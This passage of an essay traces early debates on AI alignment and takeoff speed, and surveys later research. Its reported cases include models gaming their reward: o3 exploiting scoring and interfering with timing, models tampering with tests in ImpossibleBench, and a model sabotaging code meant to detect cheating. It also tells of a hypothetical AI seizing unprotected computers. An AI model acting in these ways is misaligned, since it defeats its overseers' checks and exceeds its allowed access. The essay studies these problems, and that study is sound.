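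The dilemma holds only if a single ability both plans the machine's actions and scores their results. Hibbard's own 2001 design separated the two. Engineers first train the recogniser, then freeze it and build a much more capable machine around it. That machine could become extremely good at raising its score while the scoring stayed as crude as it was when training ended.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed on a small scale that the same training can give a program both skill and the wrong goal. They trained a program to play a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the program often steered the character past it to the far end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. The program played competently but pursued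 a goal that nobody had meant to give it.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

On 12 June Yudkowsky conceded part of Hibbard's point, that a superintelligence could tell a tiny smiley face from a smiling human. An ordinary neural network could too, because the two images are different strings of ones and zeros, and a program only has to check whether the strings match. But he argued that classifying means deciding which of many different things belong together, and the images don't contain that information. Nothing in a photograph of a tank marks it as an example of a tank. If the army had wanted a weather detector, it could have supplied the same photographs with the same labels, and a network that learned to detect tanks would have learned the wrong thing.

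He illustrated this with two sets of data. People use the first to train the AI, and the AI encounters the second after it has become a superintelligence. The table shows how two possible rules would sort both sets.

| Items | Number | Rule A: a human smile | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: human smiles | 3 | Plus | Plus |
| First set: dogs, cats, boats and a car | 12 | Minus | Minus |
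| Second set: human smiles | 2 | Plus | Plus |
| Second set: tiny smiley faces | 3 | Minus | Plus |
| Second set: dogs, cats, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | 13 | Minus | Minus |

Both rules get all fifteen training examples right, so the trainers cannot tell from the training results which one the AI has learned. The rules disagree about three of the eighteen new items, and these are the three that matter. Other rules also fit the training examples, since there are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort the eighteen new items into two groups, and the fifteen labels logically rule out none of them. The learner's built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others has to narrow the choice. Yudkowsky called this the AI's "prior state" and said the builders would have to put the missing information there.

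The trainers could also label some tiny smiley faces as minus. This would remove rule B, but not a rule that accepts waxworks, or one that accepts people with permanently paralysed smiles. Yudkowsky's worry was that a superintelligence could create things its trainers had never imagined and so had never labelled.

He also claimed that more computing power would not help, since a neural network "the size of a planet" would have made the same mistake from the same examples. That may be true of a network that has only the photographs, but a superintelligence would presumably also know a great deal about the people who took them, and could work out that an army is more likely to want a tank detector than a weather detector. The labellers' intention is a fact about the world, and a more intelligent machine should be better at discovering it. The machine would still need a reason to use what it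 discovered, and Hibbard tried to give one in his last reply.

### Could human agreement be the training signal?

On 15 June Hibbard pointed out that people constantly rely on one another to classify things in much the same way, and would not understand each other otherwise. Although some cases are borderline, hardly anyone would call a microscopic smiley face a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. Yudkowsky thought the phrase "recognize as accurately as any human" was misleading because it implied that the right answer was a property of the data, and Hibbard agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was better.

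He had already described a design of this kind two years earlier. Hibbard, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, proposed two layers of learning:

- The first layer learns to recognise humans and their happiness. Its reward is agreement from the humans it currently recognises.
- The second layer learns how to act in the world. Its reward is human happiness, as the first layer has learned to recognise it.

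Neither layer stops learning. This at least partly answers the objection about timing, because when the machine first makes smiley faces, people can still tell it that they don't count. Hibbard also wanted the machine to give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it would not accept years of misery for a moment's pleasure. He proposed that it keep counting people after death, as unhappy as possible, so that it would have no reward for killing unhappy people.

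Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old proposal and the new one. If the first layer's reward is a signal that stands for agreement, the machine can manufacture the signal. In his example, the machine makes tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" instead of smiley faces.

The second layer of Hibbard's design is rewarded according to what the first layer counts as happiness, so it can gain by feeding the first layer false agreement until almost anything counts. This problem remains even if, as a defender might say, the first layer cannot build speakers because only the second layer acts. The design is also circular, because the humans whose agreement matters are those the machine currently recognises as human. If it starts to recognise the wrong things as human, their agreement will affect how it is corrected.

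Hibbard never answered the point about the speakers. His reply of 15 June quotes the passage but comments only on the remark about planet-sized neural networks, which he said he had never recommended. His argument from consensus assumes that the machine's reward tracks what people really think, and Yudkowsky had given him a case in which it would not.

Yudkowsky left at least as much unanswered. Hibbard had asked him either to prove that reinforcement learning must go wrong or to attack the strongest version of the proposal, and had listed six features of that version. The machine would keep relearning to recognise people as they changed. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to change the number of people, and weigh unhappiness more heavily than happiness. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long run and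 how people affect one another. Yudkowsky dismissed most of this as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He insisted that his reasons were general, but he gave no proof and said that he had to move on. He also did not explain how anyone could put the right information into an AI's prior state. Hibbard said that Yudkowsky had surely not repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*, but Yudkowsky could think of no positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, apart perhaps from a standard result in probability.

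On 7 June a third member of SL4, Robin Lee Powell, raised a better objection than the ones about smiley faces and speakers. Powell said that the machine in Hibbard's six points would locate people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which involves love, meaningful work and curious conversation. He said that Powell would never do this to anyone, and asked why a machine that understood people equally well would. Powell replied, "Because *I* care about what people say they want," and said the machine would care only about making them happy. Hibbard responded that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take it into account.

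The charge of stupidity doesn't apply to the machine in Powell's case, which correctly identifies who is human and may fully understand that its victims would have refused. Whether Hibbard's answer works depends on whose judgment counts. People whose pleasure centres are permanently switched on might report complete satisfaction, and if the machine keeps relearning from them, those reports would shape what it counts as happiness.

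### How Hibbard's position changed

In later papers Hibbard took up versions of the problem himself, starting with machines that deceive themselves. Ring and Orseau had imagined an agent with a "delusion box" that can alter its observations before they reach it. An agent that maximizes reward can use the box to set its reward permanently to the maximum of 1. If *r* is the average reward it could earn without the box, and *p* is the probability it gives to the box being real, then using the box is worth at least *p* and refusing it is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). When *r* is 0.9, the box is the better choice once *p* passes about 0.91, and the agent can bring *p* arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.

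In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that the agent should score the state of the world as it understands it, rather than what it observes. He gave his dogs as an example. He could not see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Their happiness was one of his motives, so he had no wish to delude himself about it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) analyses a related kind of agent and finds that it has no incentive to deceive itself, though Hibbard considered his own version different in spirit.

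This solution requires the designers to specify in advance what the agent should look for in its model of the world, because the agent has to learn that model. They might do this with text, pictures and recordings of people. The agent then searches its model for something that matches. If a smiley face also matches, the problem disputed in 2006 returns. Hibbard acknowledged that such specifications are prior assumptions about the environment, and Yudkowsky had said the builders would have to supply something similar.

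Hibbard repeated his old argument in *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director. He wrote that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". He thought getting the first superintelligence to maximise human values would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

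Hibbard then argued that a wide range of ways of combining people's values would rule out human extinction, because every reasonable person gives it the lowest possible value. Muehlhauser doubted this, because some philosophers believe extinction would be preferable to continued suffering, and most people think some fates are worse than death. A machine told to prevent extinction would also need a definition of "human". Hibbard withdrew the word "broad" from his claim about the range of solutions and admitted he had no proof that the technical problem could be solved. He attributed their disagreement to different intuitions. He remained more worried about a machine that had a very accurate model of its wealthy owners' values and served nobody else.

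Hibbard (2014) conceded more in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that the 2001 proposal could lead AI to "alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness", and an illustration shows a machine performing brain surgery on the person it is meant to help. This is closer to Powell's objection than to Yudkowsky's, because the machine tampers with real people instead of replacing them. But Hibbard credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about machines that follow simple instructions to harmful ends, and the title page lists MIRI (formerly SIAI) as one of Hibbard's two affiliations.

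The book's remedy uses two agents. The first only watches people and builds a model of the world, including a model of each person. The second acts. To judge a possible future, it shows that future to the modelled people, asks each to rate it from 0 to 1, and averages the answers. It asks them as they were before it began to act, so it gains nothing by making people like what it does to them, for example by operating on their brains. The method depends on the quality of the model. Hibbard himself warns that any such score only approximates what the designers intended, and that the difference could lead an AI to violate those intentions.

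### Training on human approval

Companies now train chatbots by a method much like Hibbard's two layers. People compare pairs of answers, one network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and a second network receives rewards based on those predictions. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The method has made language models useful to hundreds of millions of people, which supports Hibbard's idea that human judgment can train a machine where written rules cannot.

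Training on human judgments also goes wrong in the way Yudkowsky described. In OpenAI's account of the 2017 work, a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object while people judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping. It did this because the training rewarded whatever looked right to the judges and the trick was easier to learn than grasping, not because the program was intelligent or deceitful.

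In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect score. They used one large network in place of human judges, trained other networks to imitate its scores, and then optimised the language model against the imitations. At first both scores rose, but with enough optimisation the large network's score began to fall while the imitation's kept rising. A machine that optimises harder than today's would presumably be better at finding whatever errors remain in such a score.

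Human approval, even when it is genuine, can also be a poor measure of what is good for people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said several changes had combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Knowing and caring

Language models can accurately describe much of what people value. If asked whether a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces would make humanity happy, a current model will answer no and give sensible reasons. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that this should count against the early pessimists. On his reading, they had expected it to be very hard to get a machine to judge outcomes roughly as people do, but GPT-4 could already do so.

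The usual reply is that a superintelligence could know what its makers meant without caring about it. Rob Bensinger had made this case ten years earlier in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, and people often illustrate it with evolution. Natural selection shaped human beings to leave descendants, and many people know this and still use contraception. Understanding where their desires came from does not make them want more children. Richard Loosemore, another veteran of SL4, objected in 2014 that a machine hardly deserves to be called intelligent if it pursues a goal that it can see contradicts its makers' plain intentions. But this is Hibbard's dilemma again, and it has the same weakness, because a machine can be good at achieving a goal without questioning it.

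The 2006 thread partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from people, and his complaint was about which of them its goals would favour. His defenders are right about that. But he also thought that getting a machine to draw the line where people draw it was a huge problem which "brute intelligence" could not solve. Language models have since learned much of the human consensus from ordinary text, as Hibbard had expected an intelligent machine to do. Engineers can now use that knowledge as part of the training signal, which nobody could do in 2006. The unsolved problem is getting a machine to act on that knowledge when another course would score higher.

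METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this directly in 2025. It reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 had raised its scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring of programming and research tasks. In one task, instead of making a program run faster as instructed, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, returned that, and interfered with the timing. METR caught such behaviour in 0.7% of 1,087 attempts at one set of tasks, and in 30.4% of 128 attempts at another, where the model could usually see how the scoring worked. When the researchers asked o3 ten times whether its solution was what the user had intended, it answered no every time.

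Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a test that makes cheating easy to count. They took ordinary programming tasks and altered the automatic checks to contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can pass, so a model that passes has either followed the checks instead of the instructions or tampered with the checks. In one version, based on repairs to real software, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. These tests use situations that reward cheating, so the figures do not measure how often a model cheats in everyday use. They do show that a model can correctly describe what its users intend and still act against it.

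A third experiment comes close to Yudkowsky's two datasets. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks earned rewards. It learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the training. Asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with an added line telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. What the model learned from being rewarded for cheating depended on how the instructions had presented it.

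## How fast would AI improve, and why could the debaters not agree?

People's options for dealing with a dangerous AI depend on how much time they have. If AI takes decades to rise from human level to superintelligence, its makers can study each version and governments can pass laws. If it takes a week, the outcome depends entirely on the first design.

Goertzel pointed out on SL4 in May 2003 that much of the quarrel over safety came from disagreement about how fast AI would improve. Some members thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, in which one radical insight would set a particular system improving itself until it became superintelligent within days or months. Others expected the soft takeoff that Vinge had hoped for, gradual enough to allow time for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought that much of what SIAI said applied to a hard takeoff, while Hibbard was exploring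 safeguards for a soft one. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find reassuring.

Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that years or decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. A machine would need long experience to learn good judgment, as people do. It would also have to connect words to sensory experience, because he thought nobody could reason intelligently about horses without having seen, heard, smelled or touched one. During that time the public would become frightened, and politicians would not allow unregulated AI, just as they do not allow unregulated nuclear power. Hibbard thought that AI without regulation would almost certainly be unsafe, but he admitted that regulation would be irrelevant if the singularity came too quickly for governments to act.

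His remark about horses now looks wrong, since language models trained mostly on text discuss horses competently. His admission about time still holds. Two people can agree completely about what a machine should value and still want opposite policies because they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast AI would improve on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), "foom" being their word for a sudden explosion of ability. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance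 below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Gains that feed back

Yudkowsky started from the observation that past improvers stayed nearly constant while their products got better. Evolution produced ever better animals through much the same process of mutation and selection, and humans produced ever better tools with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that can rewrite its own code would be both improver and product. If someone asked it for a better way to store and retrieve memories and it found one, it could install the result in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

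He compared this to a $100 bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $100 after ten years. An owner who reinvests every payment at the same rate has gained $159, and the gap keeps widening. Reinvestment changes the equation from *y* = *f*(*t*), where output depends only on time, to d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), where the speed of growth depends on how much has already accumulated.

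Feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron can set off fissions that release more neutrons. Physicists call the average number of neutrons each one leads to *k*. If *k* is 0.9994, the reaction dies away, and 1,000 neutrons fall to 500 after about 1,155 generations. If *k* is 1.0006, the reaction grows, and 1,000 neutrons become 2,000 over the same number of generations. Yudkowsky used *k* as a metaphor for how many further improvements each improvement makes possible.

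A simple equation shows the same threshold for a machine. Suppose the machine's ability, *A*, starts at 1, and the machine adds 0.1 × *A*^*e* to it each year. Economists call the exponent *e* an elasticity, meaning that when ability rises by 1%, the yearly addition rises by about *e*%.

| Year | Ability if *e* = 0.5 | Ability if *e* = 1 | Ability if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
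| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

When *e* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the machine improves. At 1 it stays at 10%. Above 1 it keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. A real machine would run out of energy, materials or possible improvements before then, but it might already be far beyond human ability. For the first ten years, the explosive case looks like moderately fast progress.

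Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve explosively. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine code, can make its own code faster once, perhaps by 50%, and then has nothing more to gain. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, improved some of its own rules for discovering rules and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought a soft, or gradual, takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a "keyhole" too narrow to hit by chance.

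The table suggests that the keyhole is wider than this. With *e* at 0.5, the machine quadruples its ability in twenty years and keeps growing without stalling or exploding, and many other values below 1 give similar results. Yudkowsky therefore needed evidence that the returns to intelligence are high, and he took it from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and later steps in its evolution did not take ten times as long as earlier ones, so better brains had apparently not become much harder to find. Hanson answered that the difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far too small to show this, and that researchers in any field make the easiest discoveries first.

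Yudkowsky also expected sudden jumps for reasons other than self-improvement. In one of his examples, an AI calculates that its planned changes to itself will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and has 10,000 times as much hardware. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the changes will take five years instead of fifty. He also noted that neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. If someone learned how to use such processors for thinking, the speed of thought could jump suddenly.

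### The record of past growth

Hanson started from history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, first written in 1998, he fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. The curve consisted of long periods of steady growth separated by abrupt changes in the growth rate.

| Mode of growth | Began about | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | – |
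| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| A next mode, if similar | – | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The actual world economy takes longer than 6.3 years to double because, in Hanson's model, industry has not fully replaced farming. The last row applies the two earlier speed-ups to the industrial figure. In 2008 Hanson gave a slightly wider range for the new doubling time, a week to a month, and thought the change would take a few years at most. He thought another transition might already be overdue, and would be substantially overdue if none came within a century.

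Hanson's forecast was extreme compared with those of most economists. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. He expected that copies of human brains running on computers would probably bring about this growth, and that they were two to six decades away. He expected the growth to happen across the world economy rather than inside one machine.

The forecast rests on only two past speed-ups, and the table's figures for world output over most of the two million years are guesses based on population estimates. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the probability of a break at between a quarter and a half.

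### One project or the whole economy?

Yudkowsky observed that most people who doubted the explosion objected to its speed, but Hanson objected to the idea that it would happen in one place. He introduced this objection with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that improve one another, keeps them secret, and plans to emerge when it can undersell every industry in the world. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

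Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with video conferencing and linked text. Although the team had the right idea decades early and tried to apply it to its own work, it did not become radically productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

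Yudkowsky found it flabbergasting that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. The mouse made computers easier to use but didn't change the engineers' brains, so very little of the gain fed back into further improvements. Hanson's general point still stands, though. In a 2010 post, he imagined theorists who claimed that a deep mathematical theory of cities let them design one worth trillions more than New York. Nobody believes in such a theory, because a city works well by getting a great many details right, and Hanson thought the same was probably true of minds.

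Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether gains would spread. Hanson listed conditions that keep rivals close together, such as leaks of information, shared standards and firms that need one another's products. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out all others, but that farming and industry spread to many peoples, mainly because information had become harder to contain. Yudkowsky replied that AI programs could hardly trade what they had learned. In 2008 each had its own design, and almost nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new system. A program could install an improvement in itself far more easily than sell it to a program built differently, he argued, so the gains would accumulate in one place. Humans would benefit least of all, because nobody can install such improvements in a brain.

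### The inside view and the outside view

Each man thought the other was reasoning in the wrong way. An inside view is a forecast based on how the case at hand works, and an outside view is one based on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman liked to illustrate the difference with a team he once led that was writing a school textbook. The members estimated from their plans that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long comparable teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight years to finish.

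Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works better when a new project resembles many old ones, and that engineers can calculate the path of an untested moon rocket because they know exactly how its parts behave. He thought a self-improving AI fit neither case, so he recommended a "weak inside view", which traces causes but draws only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence leans heavily to one side. It could support the conclusion that progress should speed up, but not that the doubling time should halve. He admitted that he had never thought of checking his theory against historical growth rates until Hanson suggested it.

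Hanson tried to check Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement itself matter most, then writing and science should have caused the great accelerations of human history. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. He thought industry owed more to networks of specialists than to scientific thinking, which had appeared several times before without much effect. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory. That reply protects the theory from the historical evidence, but it also means that history gives the theory little support.

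More broadly, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had made up. He argued that anyone can invent a theory of a distant event, so people should use ideas that have already worked on familiar ones. Hundreds of economists had spent decades testing theories of growth. Hanson had asked Vinge for more precise claims in 1998, and now he wanted Yudkowsky to provide the kind of detail that economists put into a model.

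Yudkowsky answered that several theories can fit past data equally well but lead to different predictions. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, might depend on the passage of time, on growing research spending, or on the work of human engineers thinking at human speed. The three explanations diverge once computers do the engineering. He also found that in Hanson's own model of an economy with intelligent machines, workers became cheaper but never thought faster. Hanson defended this as standard practice, since economists usually start by treating labour as one quantity. Yudkowsky was right on this point, because the model left out the faster thinking that they were arguing about.

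The choice of comparison class caused similar trouble. Hanson grouped the coming of AI with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky thought only the origin of life was comparable, and said that giving all these events one name nearly assumed the conclusion. Hanson then offered a less flattering comparison, the "hockey stick" sales forecasts that new companies often show investors, which are flat at first and then shoot upwards. Even if half of a company's mathematical models predict billions in profit and half predict slow growth, an investor should doubt the billions, because few companies ever make them. This reply weakens the keyhole argument, which also counted possible models instead of actual cases. Yudkowsky could respond that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do make billions.

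### Why two rational people should not disagree

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew a theorem that implied their disagreement should not have lasted. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved it in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He showed that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they start with the same prior (the same probabilities before they see any evidence), each updates correctly on private evidence, and their resulting probabilities for the event are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

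Surprisingly, they need not share their evidence. Suppose someone draws a 1 from nine cards numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob, without seeing it, have to say how likely it is to be a 3 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8, or is the 9. Each knows which ranges the other could be told.

1. Alice knows the card is 1, 2 or 3, and says "one third".
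2. Bob knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and says "one half".
3. Alice says "one third" again.
4. Bob now changes his answer to "one third".

Alice's second answer is the same as her first, which tells Bob that the card is not a 4. If it had been, she would have known at first only that it was 4, 5 or 6, and Bob's "one half" would have ruled out 5 and 6, making her certain. Bob can infer this even though he never learns exactly what Alice saw.

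By this reasoning, each man should have treated the other's estimate as evidence and revised his own, until Hanson's 1% and Yudkowsky's 10% converged. Yudkowsky remarked during the debate that they both knew "disagreement is not allowed" and yet they went on disagreeing.

The theorem did not settle the matter because its conditions did not hold, most clearly the one concerning rationality. Bob changes his mind only because he trusts Alice to calculate correctly, but Yudkowsky wrote that each debater found it more obvious that the other was "just plain wrong" than that the other was rational. A debater who thinks this will treat his opponent's refusal to budge as a sign of stubbornness rather than a reason to reconsider.

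Their opinions were not common knowledge either. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's argument to answer it, and Yudkowsky replied with a different one. When Yudkowsky later summarised Hanson's expectations, he warned that he might be attacking a straw man. Even the 10% figure was Hanson's guess at what Yudkowsky believed. Hanson had argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that people can reasonably keep different priors only if they also disagree about how those priors arose. Neither man could easily claim that his own prior was especially reliable.

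Agreement would not have shown who was right, since two perfectly rational people can agree on something false. It might not have changed much in practice either. Even a 3% chance that one machine takes over the world would be a good reason to pay some people to work on the problem, which Hanson already supported.

### What the figures of 2025 and 2026 show

In 2008 nobody could measure how much AI contributed to AI research, because it contributed almost nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) now provides much the kind of model Hanson asked for, built around the feedback Yudkowsky described. In this model, growth accelerates by itself only if the total elasticity (*e* in the table above) is greater than 1. In established industries from farming to semiconductors it has been well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more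 researchers. This supports Hanson's point about low-hanging fruit. AI adds a second loop, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms.

Suppose research effort rises by 10%. Based on recent trends, the paper assumes that algorithms eventually become about 10% more efficient, meaning that they need less computing for the same result. This raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, by about 0.6 points. To keep the loop going, those 0.6 points must raise research effort by another 10%, or about 15% per point.

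The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The original 10% gain then leads to a further gain of only about 5.5%, which leads to another of about 3%, and so on until the gains die out. In Yudkowsky's terms, *k* is about 0.56.

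Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research also needs computers for experiments, so faster engineers speed up research as a whole by less. Both problems would mean that the true loop is weaker than calculated. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the value of each extra point seems to be rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

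An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI finds a way to do one of them with a hundredth of the computing. The total falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Further progress then depends on the other process, which AI may not be able to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, and think AI may advance rapidly in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, before it does so in the wider economy. This possibility lies between the stall and the explosion that Yudkowsky described.

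Rapid progress does not by itself show that *k* has passed 1. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. But companies have also been spending far more on computing, which would speed up progress even without feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction using a "reproduction number" that corresponds to *k*. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. The table's column for *e* = 1.5 shows how this delay could happen.

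The companies' own measures have risen steeply. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which is possible only if the share started at 1% or less. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, a rating it made using its own models. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", though people still set its research priorities.

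All of these figures come from companies that profit when investors believe them, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The figures do show that the feedback Yudkowsky described now exists, but not how strong it is. Knowing the share of research budgets spent on running AI models would help, but that number was still unpublished when Cunningham and colleagues looked for it.

### How the two positions have fared

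In December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that his theory ruled out programmers improving an AI smoothly past the level of very clever humans without the AI gaining insight into its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. The theory allowed a smooth rise to average human ability using enormous amounts of hardware, though this would count somewhat against it. The history of language models looks a good deal like such a smooth rise. Researchers improved them with more data and computing, and the models passed most people at programming and mathematics without an intelligence explosion. But Yudkowsky expected the real explosion only once an AI could do AI research as well as the researchers, and that test is only now beginning.

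Yudkowsky was also wrong about sharing between AI projects. Developers today routinely download a model that someone else has trained and adapt it, or train a new model on an existing model's answers. Several companies have models of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson described than to one project working alone in a basement.

Hanson did worse at predicting what the machines would be like. He expected copies of human brains to come first, and nobody has made one. He also defended Cyc, Lenat's project to type in common sense by hand, as a reasonable route to AI. Language models have since learned most of that common sense from text. Yudkowsky had said that a machine could hardly reach human-like skill in a field such as biological research without also being able to learn many other jobs, and the leading systems are general.

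New evidence has not led Yudkowsky and Hanson to agree. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a world-class player, Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple design can overtake centuries of human knowledge very quickly. Hanson replied that Go is a single narrow task, and that the dispute was about general ability. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he wrote that the intelligence explosion scenario requires too many unlikely assumptions: one system finds a far better way to improve itself, its goals change radically, and its owners notice nothing until it is too late. He gave the whole scenario much less than a 1% chance.

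Yudkowsky, by contrast, grew more worried. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever company built it. Unlike the claim Hanson rejects, this one does not require a single project to leave the others behind. But the two men's views of the danger are now much further apart than 1% and 10%.

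## Who should decide what such a machine values?

Even a machine that did exactly what its makers meant could be a disaster for everyone else. This was the political half of Hibbard's quarrel with SIAI, which he opened on 9 May 2003 with a critique of the institute's guidelines. (One of its four points, about Bayesian reasoning, concerned what intelligence is.)

Hibbard expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, and thought many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But wealthy organisations would read the research, buy it or hire the researchers, and a government might seize it. The strongest AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" owned by such organisations, while researchers had $5,000 machines on their desks. Corporations would design their AIs to make profits, and governments would design theirs to gain political and military power. He thought the dangerous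 machines would be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. In his view, only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everybody's interests, through a government agency that monitored AI development and enforced rules.

He also complained that SIAI's guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a company could define them to suit itself and still follow the guidelines.

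SIAI had taken nearly the opposite view in *Creating Friendly AI*. It expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable", and trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem. It also did not expect the rich to keep the benefits. Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly superintelligence would not care how many "green pieces of paper" anyone owned, and would presumably offer each living person a six-billionth of the solar system. Yudkowsky was assuming that the machine would already care about everyone, but Hibbard feared that its owners would not want it to.

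### "There is nothing to fight over"

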